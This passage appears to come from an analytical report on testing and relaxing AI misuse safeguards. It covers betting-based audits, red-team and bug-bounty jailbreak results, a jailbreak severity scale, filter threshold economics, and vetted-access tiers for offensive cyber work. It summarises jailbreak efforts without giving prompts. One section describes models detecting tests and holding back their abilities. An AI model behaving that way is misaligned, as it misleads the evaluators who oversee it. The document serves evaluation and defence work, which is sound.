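*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary statistical methods fail when testers choose each case based on earlier results and, as often happens, stop when they find a failure. If testers keep checking a standard significance test as they go, it will eventually indicate that the system misses its target even when it doesn't. And because they look for difficult cases, their results can't be used to estimate average performance.

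Zhou and colleagues propose a test based on betting, in which the tester may choose cases freely and stop at any time. Suppose a developer claims that its filter blocks at least 98% of every sizeable group of harmful requests, but the tester suspects that the true figure for some groups is 90%. The tester starts with a stake of 1. Every miss multiplies the stake by 0.10/0.02, or 5, and every block multiplies it by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.918:

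stake = 5^(misses) × 0.918^(blocks)

If the developer's claim is true, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Three misses in 20 attempts bring the stake to about 29, enough to reject the claim, while two bring it only to about 5. Zhou and colleagues found that such tests could sometimes reach a conclusion after as few as 20 observations.

It is much harder to show that a filter is good than to show that it is bad. One failure mode proves that a system is not robust, but a tester who finds none may have looked in the wrong places. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing their audit certifies the whole system only if the tester's strategy would eventually find any failure mode that exists. Their definition also covers only groups of requests above a chosen size, and a determined attacker can use a request too unusual to belong to any such group.

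For misuse, the effort an attacker needs is often a more useful measure than the share of attempts that fail. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, compares four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each of them into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A developer can compare its own system in the same way before and after relaxing a safeguard.

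### What outside testers found in Fable

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* reports that the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable 5's safeguards before launch. None of the testers found a universal jailbreak. The table shows the system card's main results from external testing on hacking.

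| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single simple task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Harmful answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
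| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one strategy, about five on another | A working Firefox attack and several simpler tasks |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful answers |

The 1,000-hour figure in Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), comes mostly from the public bug bounty, which paid outsiders for the flaws they found. Participants attacked a weaker model with nearly the same safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards were not identical, because part of the filter reads the internal activity of the particular model. Participants also couldn't automate their attacks heavily or go back a step after a block, as a real attacker might.

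Going 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak provides limited reassurance. If people of equal skill found universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, that result would still be consistent with one every 333 hours, or about a week of full-time work for nine people. The average attempt in the public bounty also took only about 36 seconds, which is not much like a patient attack on a single target.

The results depended heavily on the testers' skill. The unnamed partner and AISI tested the same final safeguards against single harmful questions. The partner tried public jailbreaks and none worked, while AISI's specialists developed a new one within hours. A developer that had hired only the partner would have concluded that the safeguards were perfect on such questions. AISI could not reliably complete long attacks in the time it had. It warned that its results were interim and that the hours it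 spent did not measure how robust Fable 5 was compared with other models.

The September tests of Fable 5.1 show why someone has to review apparent successes. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks after about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests. In one, the model had found and fixed a flaw, which Anthropic allows. In the other ten, according to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 had supplied only defensive or educational material. Six of those produced no working attack, and four produced one only after a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1's help. An easy way to check would be to give the same testers only the weaker model for the same number of hours.

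Other testers got less. 10a Labs, a security firm, sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that could serve as a weapon. Gray Swan, which runs the bug bounties with Anthropic, used an automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones. It got useful answers to two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. By the rule of three, zero successes in 100 questions is compatible with a success rate of up to 3%, and attackers who adapt might succeed more often.

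Specialists tend to find more weaknesses when they test a system over a longer period. Government testers working with Anthropic in 2025 found universal jailbreaks in earlier filters, and one jailbreak led the company to redesign the filters' structure instead of just patching that flaw. Anthropic concluded that single evaluations are useful, but that testers who know a system well uncover more complex weaknesses.

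Tests like these measure how hard it is to misuse a system once someone has access. They don't show how many people will try, or whether stored logs deter some of them. They also reveal little about identity checks, because the developer gives the testers their accounts, so those checks need separate tests.

### Scoring how bad a jailbreak is

Once testers find a jailbreak, the developer has to decide how serious it is. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the Amazon jailbreak that preceded the model's shutdown in June. Researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Many less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which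 blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but produces more false positives.

In July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, on which it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more kinds of attack |
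| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes less effort and less skill with AI models |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily |

The sum of the scores gives one of five levels: CJS-0 (none), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

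Reviewers can raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has produced a new critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if combining it with another jailbreak makes it more dangerous. Reviewers may need to raise the level because adding up the scores on each axis can understate the severity of a jailbreak that is narrow and secret but extremely harmful.

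Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and if a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. The gain from the same discovery today would be zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

That comparison is right for judging what an attacker gains from one answer, but it can understate what the technique behind it can do. A researcher who demonstrates a jailbreak responsibly may well choose an old, harmless flaw, and the same technique might also get the model to find new ones. Before assigning CJS-0, the developer should try the technique on tasks that only its own model can do.

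Developers also have an interest in scoring jailbreaks low. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, and his co-authors complain that AI companies listen to outside testers but dispute how severe their findings are and decide on their own when to fix the problems. A shared scale would at least make disagreements about severity more specific, since a tester could say which axis the company had scored too low.

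The scale can also be used to judge a relaxation, because a relaxation gives approved users the same access a jailbreak would. Capability gain and breadth apply unchanged. Ease of weaponization is at its maximum, because approved users don't have to work around any safeguards to get the access. Discoverability now measures how easily an outsider could get hold of an approved account. If a jailbreak that gave the same access would score as critical, then before granting that access the developer needs very good evidence that its logins keep outsiders out.

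### The UK institute's principles

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a five-step process for using test results to make a decision. AISI wrote it for whole systems, but a developer can follow the same steps for a single relaxation.

The developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions. This should be a requirement that a test can show is unmet, such as "Safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model", rather than a rule for users, such as "Users may not carry out cyberattacks". For a vetted group, the requirement should mention stolen accounts.

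Next it lists the safeguards it will use. AISI divides safeguards into three kinds. System safeguards stop people with access from getting harmful help, access safeguards keep attackers out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time. Lifting a filter for a vetted group removes a system safeguard, so protection depends more on the access safeguards, and more of the evidence has to show that they work.

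The third step is to gather evidence by testing both the individual components and the whole system, using several kinds of test. AISI wants third parties either to run the tests or to assess the developer's own results. The developer then plans regular retests, and finally decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the requirements are met and will stay met. AISI recommends showing this reasoning to outside reviewers and publishing a version with sensitive details removed.

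When a developer relaxes a safeguard, the principles are useful mainly for the order of their steps. A developer that writes down its requirement before testing can't quietly lower it after seeing the results. The principles don't specify how much evidence is enough.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it detects that someone is testing it. Anthropic found significant rates of this awareness in Mythos 5, the model behind Fable 5, and the model did not always mention it. The company thought this probably had not seriously undermined its overall assessment of the model's behavior, but expects the problem to grow.

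Ablation results can be wrong if the model behaves differently in tests than in real use. If it refuses more often in tests, its trained refusals will look like a better backup than they are, and removing a filter will do more harm than the test predicted. If it assumes a test is only an exercise and helps more readily, the test will exaggerate the danger. The model may also hold back its abilities, which can make a filter look less useful than it is. Suppose testers complete 30% of tasks with an unprotected model that is holding back, but would complete 60% if it did its best. If they would complete 5% with the filter on in either case, the filter appears to reduce completion by 25 percentage points when the real reduction is 55.

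This problem affects filters outside the model less, though it can still affect some of them. For example, the first stage of Fable 5's hacking filter reads the model's internal activity, which may differ when the model suspects a test.

Developers can make tests look more like ordinary work, or compare the model's behavior in tests with its behavior in stored conversations from real users. They can also suppress the internal signals linked to the model's awareness of being tested and rerun the test, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. If the model then refuses less often, the developer should use the lower refusal rate when deciding whether the trained refusals could replace a filter.

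## Narrowing a filter for all users

When a developer narrows a filter for all users, attackers get the same new answers as everyone else. The developer therefore has to know which requests the narrower filter will let through, and how many of them will be harmful.

### Moving the threshold or building a better filter

A classifier typically scores each request for how harmful it looks, and the filter blocks anything that scores above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold blocks fewer harmless requests but lets more harmful ones through, because some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones. A better classifier reduces this overlap.

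A standard simplified model shows the difference. Suppose the scores of harmless requests form a bell curve centered on 0, and the scores of harmful requests form one centered on d, each with a standard deviation of 1. For a threshold t,

share of harmless requests blocked = 1 − Φ(t)

share of harmful requests missed = Φ(t − d)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The developer can choose t freely, but has to improve the classifier to increase d. In the table, which uses invented numbers, retraining raises d from 3.17 to 3.76.

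| Filter | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original, strict threshold | 20% | 1% |
| Original, looser threshold | 3% | about 10% |
| Retrained, strict threshold | about 7.6% | 1% |
| Retrained, looser threshold | 3% | 3% |

Loosening the threshold alone lets through ten times as many harmful requests. Retraining the classifier can cut false positives by more than half without letting through any more harmful requests, and the developer can then decide whether to loosen the threshold as well. Ordinary users couldn't tell the original classifier with a looser threshold from the retrained one with a looser threshold, since both block 3% of harmless requests, but the original misses more than three times as many harmful requests.

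### Whether two more misses are worth it

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful. Replacing the strict filter with the retrained, looser one reduces the number of harmless requests blocked from about 200,000 to 30,000 and raises the number of harmful requests that get through from one to three.

Suppose each freed request is worth 50 cents to the user, a low figure because the fallback model would have answered many of them adequately. The total gain is then about $85,000, which outweighs the harm if the two extra harmful requests do less than $42,500 of damage each on average.

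| Average result of a harmful request that gets through | Harm from two more | Gain minus harm |
|---|---|---|
| A scam that costs its victims $500 | $1,000 | $84,000 |
| An attack that costs a small company $20,000 | $40,000 | $45,000 |
| A one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion pandemic | $20 million | −$19.9 million |

The filter and its error rates are the same in every row, but whether narrowing the filter is worthwhile depends on the harm. In the pandemic row, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below about one in 235 million, and nobody can estimate such a small chance to within a factor of ten.

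The result for the small company is also less favorable than it looks. Retraining the filter but keeping the strict threshold would free about 124,000 harmless requests without missing any more harmful ones. Loosening the threshold as well would free only about 46,000 more, worth about $23,000, and would cause all $40,000 of the harm. The developer should therefore retrain the filter and keep the threshold strict.

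The value of a freed request is uncertain too. If one in 10,000 comes from a clinician who would otherwise miss something that does a patient $50,000 of harm, the 170,000 freed requests include 17 such cases. This adds $850,000 to the gain, so the benefit of the change exceeds its harm unless each extra harmful request does more than about $467,500 of damage. However, the count of two extra misses assumes that attackers don't adapt. If someone sends 50 reworded versions of a request and each try is independent, the chance that at least one gets past the filter rises from 39% to 78%.

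The number of blocks is almost useless for detecting a rise in misses. In the example, total blocks fall by 85%, and they would fall by the same percentage if the new filter missed all 100 harmful requests, because harmful requests are a small part of the traffic. The developer has to measure misses separately, on requests it already knows to be harmful. To tell a miss rate of 1% from one of 3% with 80% power, it needs about 760 known harmful requests for each version of the filter.

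### The safety margin

A safety margin is a band of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks on purpose, in case a few of them are harmful or the classifier has scored them too low, so only requests that look clearly safe get through. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5's cybersecurity filter much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that it would block many more reasonable requests.

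The margin also protects against weak jailbreaks. A trick that makes a request look slightly safer than it is may get a borderline question past the filter, but not a request for working attack code. At the end of June, Anthropic believed that all the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 were of this minor kind.

Narrowing the margin can therefore make old jailbreaks more dangerous. A jailbreak that used to reach only harmless material may now reach something an attacker can use, and testing the new filter on plainly worded harmful requests would not reveal this. Before releasing a narrower filter, the developer should retry every jailbreak it knows of, including those it once dismissed as minor.

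### Reopening biology

Fable 5 launched with the chemical and biological weapons filters already used on Anthropic's recent models, plus a new filter that blocked almost all biology. During testing, Anthropic had become more worried about new kinds of weapons. In one exercise, six teams that each paired a biologist with an AI expert used the model to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist did better than all three teams that had one. Anthropic concluded that the model might replace world-class experts in a few areas.

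In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, defended launching with such broad filters. He argued that Anthropic would not have released the model without its filters, so the practical alternative to falling back to Opus 5% of the time was using Opus all of the time. This is a good argument for launching with a crude filter, but a weaker one for keeping it once a more precise filter is possible, because the developer then no longer has to choose between a crude filter and no release.

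Anthropic spent several weeks on the revision. It rewrote the filter's "constitution" (the written rules on what the classifier should block) and described the harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then used the rules to produce new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research while letting more benign questions through. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks across its products by about 85%.

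Most of the newly permitted requests concern everyday health and education, such as interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms or studying for a biology class. Healthcare professionals also get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to a weaker model, which by August was Opus 5 instead of the older Opus 4.8. Some of that work is valuable. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A filter that blocks help with toxins will also block similar projects.

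When Fable 5.1 came out in September, SVA Consulting described the updated safeguards and applied the 85% figure only to benign, elementary biology and medical questions. A working biologist may therefore see much less than an 85% improvement.

The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* called the change "a rewrite, not a removal". That is fair, but Anthropic both improved the filter and loosened it. Anthropic says that the new classifier is better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, and that the boundary has moved closer to the dual-use material, which leaves a smaller safety margin.

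Anthropic gave no false-negative rate in the August announcement. It said the new filter "generally" catches what it should, which could mean it misses one request in 1,000 or one in 20. In the summary of its September system card for Fable 5.1, it said only that the model has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. The change was probably still good, because an explanation of someone's cholesterol results gives a weapons maker almost nothing and the most dangerous subjects stayed blocked. But nobody outside the company can tell from an 85% drop in fallbacks how many requests about those subjects now get through.

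A narrower filter that was adequate for one model also needs to be tested again with each later one, because a new model can change how much filtering is needed. Without a filter or a system prompt, the model behind Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor in long test conversations about biological weapons. The instructions in Anthropic's own app helped close the gap, but customers who build their own software on the model don't automatically get those instructions.

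### Four categories of cybersecurity request

When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published the categories that its cybersecurity filter is trained to distinguish. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to break into a system, and penetration testing is an authorized attempt to break in.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's filter was meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block everything |
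| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, responding to a break-in, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

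The categories depend on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the help. Defenders also practice evading antivirus software, but Anthropic prohibits it because attackers gain far more. Work in the high-risk category may be a crime or routine for a security company, depending on who does it and whether they have permission. A filter based only on the conversation can't reliably distinguish the two, so vetting users suits these requests better than narrowing the filter for everyone.

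The list also lets users hold Anthropic to its own standard. It counts responding to a break-in as benign, so Anthropic has to call it a mistake when Fable 5's filter blocks such a request. Leading US models refused Hugging Face's staff this kind of help in July.

### Why finding flaws and writing exploits get different rules

Anthropic reasoned that finding and responsibly reporting flaws helps defenders more than attackers, as security researchers and the US government have long believed. Attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a published report or from the fix, so the filter blocks requests to write exploits automatically.

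Anthropic already allowed Opus 5, a cheaper model it released in July, to search source code for flaws. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*, the model's filters still blocked penetration testing, exploit writing and searches for flaws in compiled programs. Anthropic expected these filters to trigger about 85% less often than Fable 5's.

In September, Anthropic also gave Fable 5.1 permission to search source code. It kept the block on compiled programs because attackers often have only these to work from, while defenders usually have the source code. This distinction is imperfect. A hospital may have good reason to examine a program it bought without the source code, and criminals can read the source code of free software.

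Anthropic's test results give a better reason for the change. With safeguards off, the model behind Fable 5.1 found flaws in 78.7% of trials on a set of free software projects, compared with 79.4% for Opus 5. Users who could already search with Opus 5 therefore gained little from searching with Fable 5.1, at least for flaws like those in the test. The difference was large for exploits. Fable 5.1's underlying model achieved the most serious kind of attack in the same test on 17 targets, compared with four for Opus 5, and built a working Firefox exploit in 98.0% of trials, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5.

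But Opus 5 was itself Anthropic's product, and as with open-weight releases, a series of small steps can add up to a large one.

### Fewer interruptions in Claude Code

SVA Consulting reported that people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, should see around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1. Part of the drop comes from the new rule. In June, Fable 5's filter was correct to block a search for difficult flaws in source code, but the same block in September would be a false positive. A developer comparing false-positive rates before and after a rule change should score both filters by the same rules, or it may mistake the change in policy for a better classifier.

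The rest comes from better detection, which the filter does in two stages. A probe that reads the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes on anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate AI model then reviews the flagged conversations, and the filter combines both results to decide whether to block. The probe can therefore flag too much, since not every false alarm leads to a block. Anthropic trained the filter on examples of prohibited exchanges, added imitations of the jailbreaks that worried it most, and kept adding attacks that its automated testers generated.

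Anthropic published more evidence about missed harmful requests for this change than it had for biology. Fable 5.1's filters got the maximum score on a test of how many harmful cybersecurity requests they flagged. That is reassuring, but a test this easy can't show whether the new filter is slightly worse than the old one. Anthropic also ran a harder test, in which an automated attacker could make up to 400 calls to the model, see which ones the filter blocked, and go back to an earlier point and try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted the attacker about as well as Fable 5.

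Fable 5.1 still blocked more defensive programming than Opus 5 did. Anthropic had given Fable a wider safety margin because it was better at hacking. According to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug*, the filter could flag a simple request to log in to a cloud server as high-risk activity and trigger a fallback, even when Fable had set up the cloud account itself.

### What changed in Fable 5.2

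Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research remained blocked. If these reductions came on top of the earlier ones, biology blocks are now about 9% of their launch level and cybersecurity blocks about 16%. These estimates are rough because Anthropic measured the changes on different products and kinds of use.

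Anthropic said the new safeguards were as robust as those of Fable 5.1. Even if they are, expected harm may have risen, because it also depends on how much an attacker gains from each success. The model behind Fable 5.2 is considerably better at finding flaws than its predecessor. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said that, by his team's measures, it roughly doubled the number found. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. In July Anthropic wanted to keep this kind of flaw-finding away from the public. If Fable 5.2 is allowed to search source code as freely as Fable 5.1, anyone with an account may now be able to find some of those flaws.

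In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz describes the new model's cybersecurity safeguards as similar to those of Opus 5.5. With safeguards off, Opus 5.5 found 81.3% of a set of known flaws, compared with 89.6% for Mythos 5.2. Two months earlier, Anthropic had treated greater skill as a reason for a wider safety margin. A better classifier could justify similar safeguards for both models, but only if it misses fewer attacks. For example, if a successful jailbreak of the new model is 1.5 times as useful to an attacker, the filter must let through a third fewer attempts to keep expected harm the same.

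## Giving vetted users fewer restrictions

A narrower filter does little to help a professional penetration tester, who needs the same exploits as a criminal. OpenAI notes in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) that even a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" can help either one.

Under trusted access, the developer checks a person in advance, along with their employer and the way they log in, instead of trying to infer their purpose from each request. It then answers requests that it would refuse from a stranger. OpenAI reasons in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that risk depends on the user, the evidence that the user is trustworthy and the level of access, as well as on the model.

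Each decision therefore matters more, because a developer that approves the wrong person lets through everything that person asks for until somebody notices, whereas a filter's mistake lets through only one request.

### Whom to admit

Vetting people produces the same two kinds of error as a filter. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 50 of them mean harm.

| Check | Malicious people admitted | Legitimate people shut out |
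|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 |
| Moderate (passes 90% of legitimate applicants and 10% of malicious ones) | 5 | 995 |
| Strict (passes 70% and 2%) | 1 | 2,985 |

The moderate check shuts out about 22 legitimate people for each malicious one it stops. The strict check stops four more malicious people but shuts out another 1,990 legitimate ones, or about 500 for each extra malicious person stopped. If a malicious user would do $1 million of expected harm, the strict check is worth adopting over the moderate one only if being shut out costs a legitimate user less than about $2,000. A security team that would have prevented a single break-in loses far more than that. If the expected harm is $1 billion, as it might be for help with a pathogen, that limit rises to about $2 million and the strict check looks much better.

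OpenAI says it aims to use clear, objective criteria and automate them over time. It doesn't think it is practical or appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, individuals verify their identity, and organizations go through a business check run by Persona, an identity verification company, before OpenAI makes its own assessment. But the program's current terms also mention the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. This prioritizes applicants who would do the most good with access, and it probably favors well-known companies over equally honest but unknown researchers.

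Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets more specific requirements. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company that wants help with attacks must show that it does such work. An established testing firm can cite a recognized accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with neither must have a business registration at least a year old, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past year. Anthropic prefers evidence in public registries and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

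A criminal would find it hard to fake all of this, but the evidence is much more about the firm than about the employees who will use the model.

Applicants whom Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days. This is fair to honest applicants who forgot a document, but it also gives malicious ones more chances. If a check passes 10% of malicious applicants each time and the attempts are independent, someone who applies ten times has a 65% chance of getting in. The attempts won't be independent if reviewers compare each new application with earlier ones, so a developer that allows repeat applications should require that comparison.

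### What OpenAI unlocks

OpenAI started its program to compensate for a crude safeguard. When the company released GPT-5.3-Codex in February, its classifiers sent suspicious hacking requests to the older GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how affected developers could keep the newer model by verifying their identity. OpenAI hoped very few people would need to join, and planned to replace most checks on accounts with checks on requests. But by April it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and it later counted 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*.

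The April expansion also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's main model trained to refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI needed a separate version because switching off the filters around a model leaves its trained refusals in place.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access available in May with a user who asks for an exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses, or a filter flags the chat. With trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. If the user then asks to run the attack against a live website, GPT-5.5 refuses even with trusted access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack and tries it on a test service. The request doesn't show who owns the website, and the help is harmless only if the user has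 the owner's permission.

OpenAI had trained that first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every skill test. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that in June an updated version could reproduce 85.6% of the known flaws in one benchmark, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. The people with the fewest restrictions then also had a somewhat more skilled model, as would anyone who stole one of their accounts.

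In August OpenAI renamed its tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the filters from general-purpose models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds models specially trained to find and exploit flaws. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often the company's models complied with a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits.

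| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters raised the figure by only half a percentage point because the model itself refused nearly everything in the set. The filters and the trained refusals backed each other up on these requests. Blue should make more difference for work that the model will do but the filters interrupt, such as investigating a break-in. Like any refusal rate, these numbers don't show how much an attacker could do with the answers.

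The line between permitted and forbidden work has also moved. In May OpenAI listed credential theft among the things its safeguards would still block for trusted users. One of its August examples is a request for a tool that bypasses the Mac's password store and decrypts Chrome's cookies, which can give someone access to another person's accounts. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused the request, but GPT-5.6-Cyber helped. Professional testers need such tools to imitate thieves. But once the model supplies them, whether users break the ban on credential theft depends on what they do with the tools, which isn't visible to the model.

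OpenAI now relaxes safeguards on its newest models for fewer people. Blue-tier users get fewer refusals with GPT-6 Sol, but an organization needs Red-tier access for the same treatment with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval. In August OpenAI described both tiers as available to approved individuals, but individuals can now apply only for Blue. A few have Red as an exception.

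### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic began with far fewer users. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations through Project Glasswing, and in June it added 150 more, including power, water and healthcare companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

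In August, Anthropic made Mythos 5 available in its Claude Security product, and *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) announced plans to widen access further. In October, the company opened Mythos models to applicants through the Cyber Verification Program. The program had previously offered one level of access to less capable models, and now has three levels.

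| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Responding to break-ins, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
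| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Anthropic expects most operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, to need only Defense Access, since they repair and monitor their systems far more often than they attack them. Running such infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access, the top tier. Anthropic reviews every application for that tier together with the US government, and applicants have to list what they can't do with Red Team Access.

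Some activities remain prohibited in every tier, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working), extortion and physical damage. Anthropic also prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, but someone using a stolen account is unlikely to state it. The program changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so approved users who ask about biological viruses face the same filters as everyone else.

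OpenAI offers relaxed versions of its newest models only to the higher tier. Anthropic includes Mythos 5.2 in every tier, so even an independent researcher can use it, and varies which tasks the filters allow. A lone defender therefore gets a better tool from Anthropic. But Anthropic's filters have to distinguish confirming a flaw, which Defense Access covers, from developing an exploit, which it doesn't, and the two can look almost the same. Anthropic acknowledges that the filters will still block some permitted work by approved users.

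### Stolen accounts and insiders

Many account thieves use phishing, luring people to a fake login page where they enter their password and the code from their phone. A hardware security key prevents this because it responds only to the real site. OpenAI requires individuals in its program to have at least one. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide for the program, the secret on the key must be impossible to copy, and a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count.

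OpenAI's support staff also can't reset passwords or replace keys on these accounts, which stops attackers from getting around strong logins by deceiving the help desk, a common tactic. A user who has lost every key needs a recovery code and then has to wait 48 hours. A user who has also lost the codes may lose the account permanently.

An API key works for anyone who copies it, so Anthropic makes organizations with Defense Access replace their keys at least every seven days. If a key leaks at a random moment in its life, the thief can use it for three and a half days on average, compared with about six months for a key that lasts a year. This helps a lot against slow projects, but a thief who wants one piece of attack code needs only an evening. Anthropic will therefore stop allowing API keys in this tier from 15 December 2026, and customers' software will have to use temporary credentials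 that depend on where it is running. Anthropic already requires organizations in the two higher tiers to turn off API keys in its developer console.

The console can enforce that rule because a workspace stays inactive until it complies. Anthropic takes the customer's word on other rules. For example, organizations that want Red Team Access attest that they carry out background checks, control their own devices and restrict outgoing network traffic. A careless company can also sign this attestation, so Anthropic would learn more by auditing a random sample of these organizations.

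None of these logins stops an employee who has a key and decides to misuse it. In the earlier example of a group with 2,000 seats, a stronger login kept out nearly all the thieves but didn't reduce the number of malicious staff. Limiting the number of users helps against both. Anthropic allows only members of the team named in the application to use the two higher tiers, counts every administrator as a user, and suspends access for all of an organization's console workspaces if the organization exceeds its limit.

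Defense Access has a weak spot on Anthropic's Team plan, where approval applies to every user in the organization. If a company has 100 employees on the plan and only five do security work, it has 20 times as many accounts with relaxed safeguards as it needs, and a thief can try to steal any of them. Companies on the Enterprise plan can give access to particular roles instead.

OpenAI has fixed a similar weakness. At first, companies could request access for their entire team by default. Now the relaxed mode stays off after approval until an owner enables it for particular users or projects, and people using the Codex app must also flip a switch. The switch protects against accidental use more than against stolen accounts, since a thief can flip it too. Limiting access to chosen users helps against theft because fewer accounts have the relaxed mode.

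### Passing the model on to customers

Suppose an approved security firm builds a chat service that forwards its customers' questions to a model with fewer restrictions. Anyone who signs up gets most of what an approved user gets, although the model's developer has vetted only the firm. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms therefore restrict approved organizations to internal work.

That restriction would shut out most small businesses, which buy their security from somebody else. Both companies have responded with a separate approval for firms that serve customers. Anthropic divides the possibilities into three:

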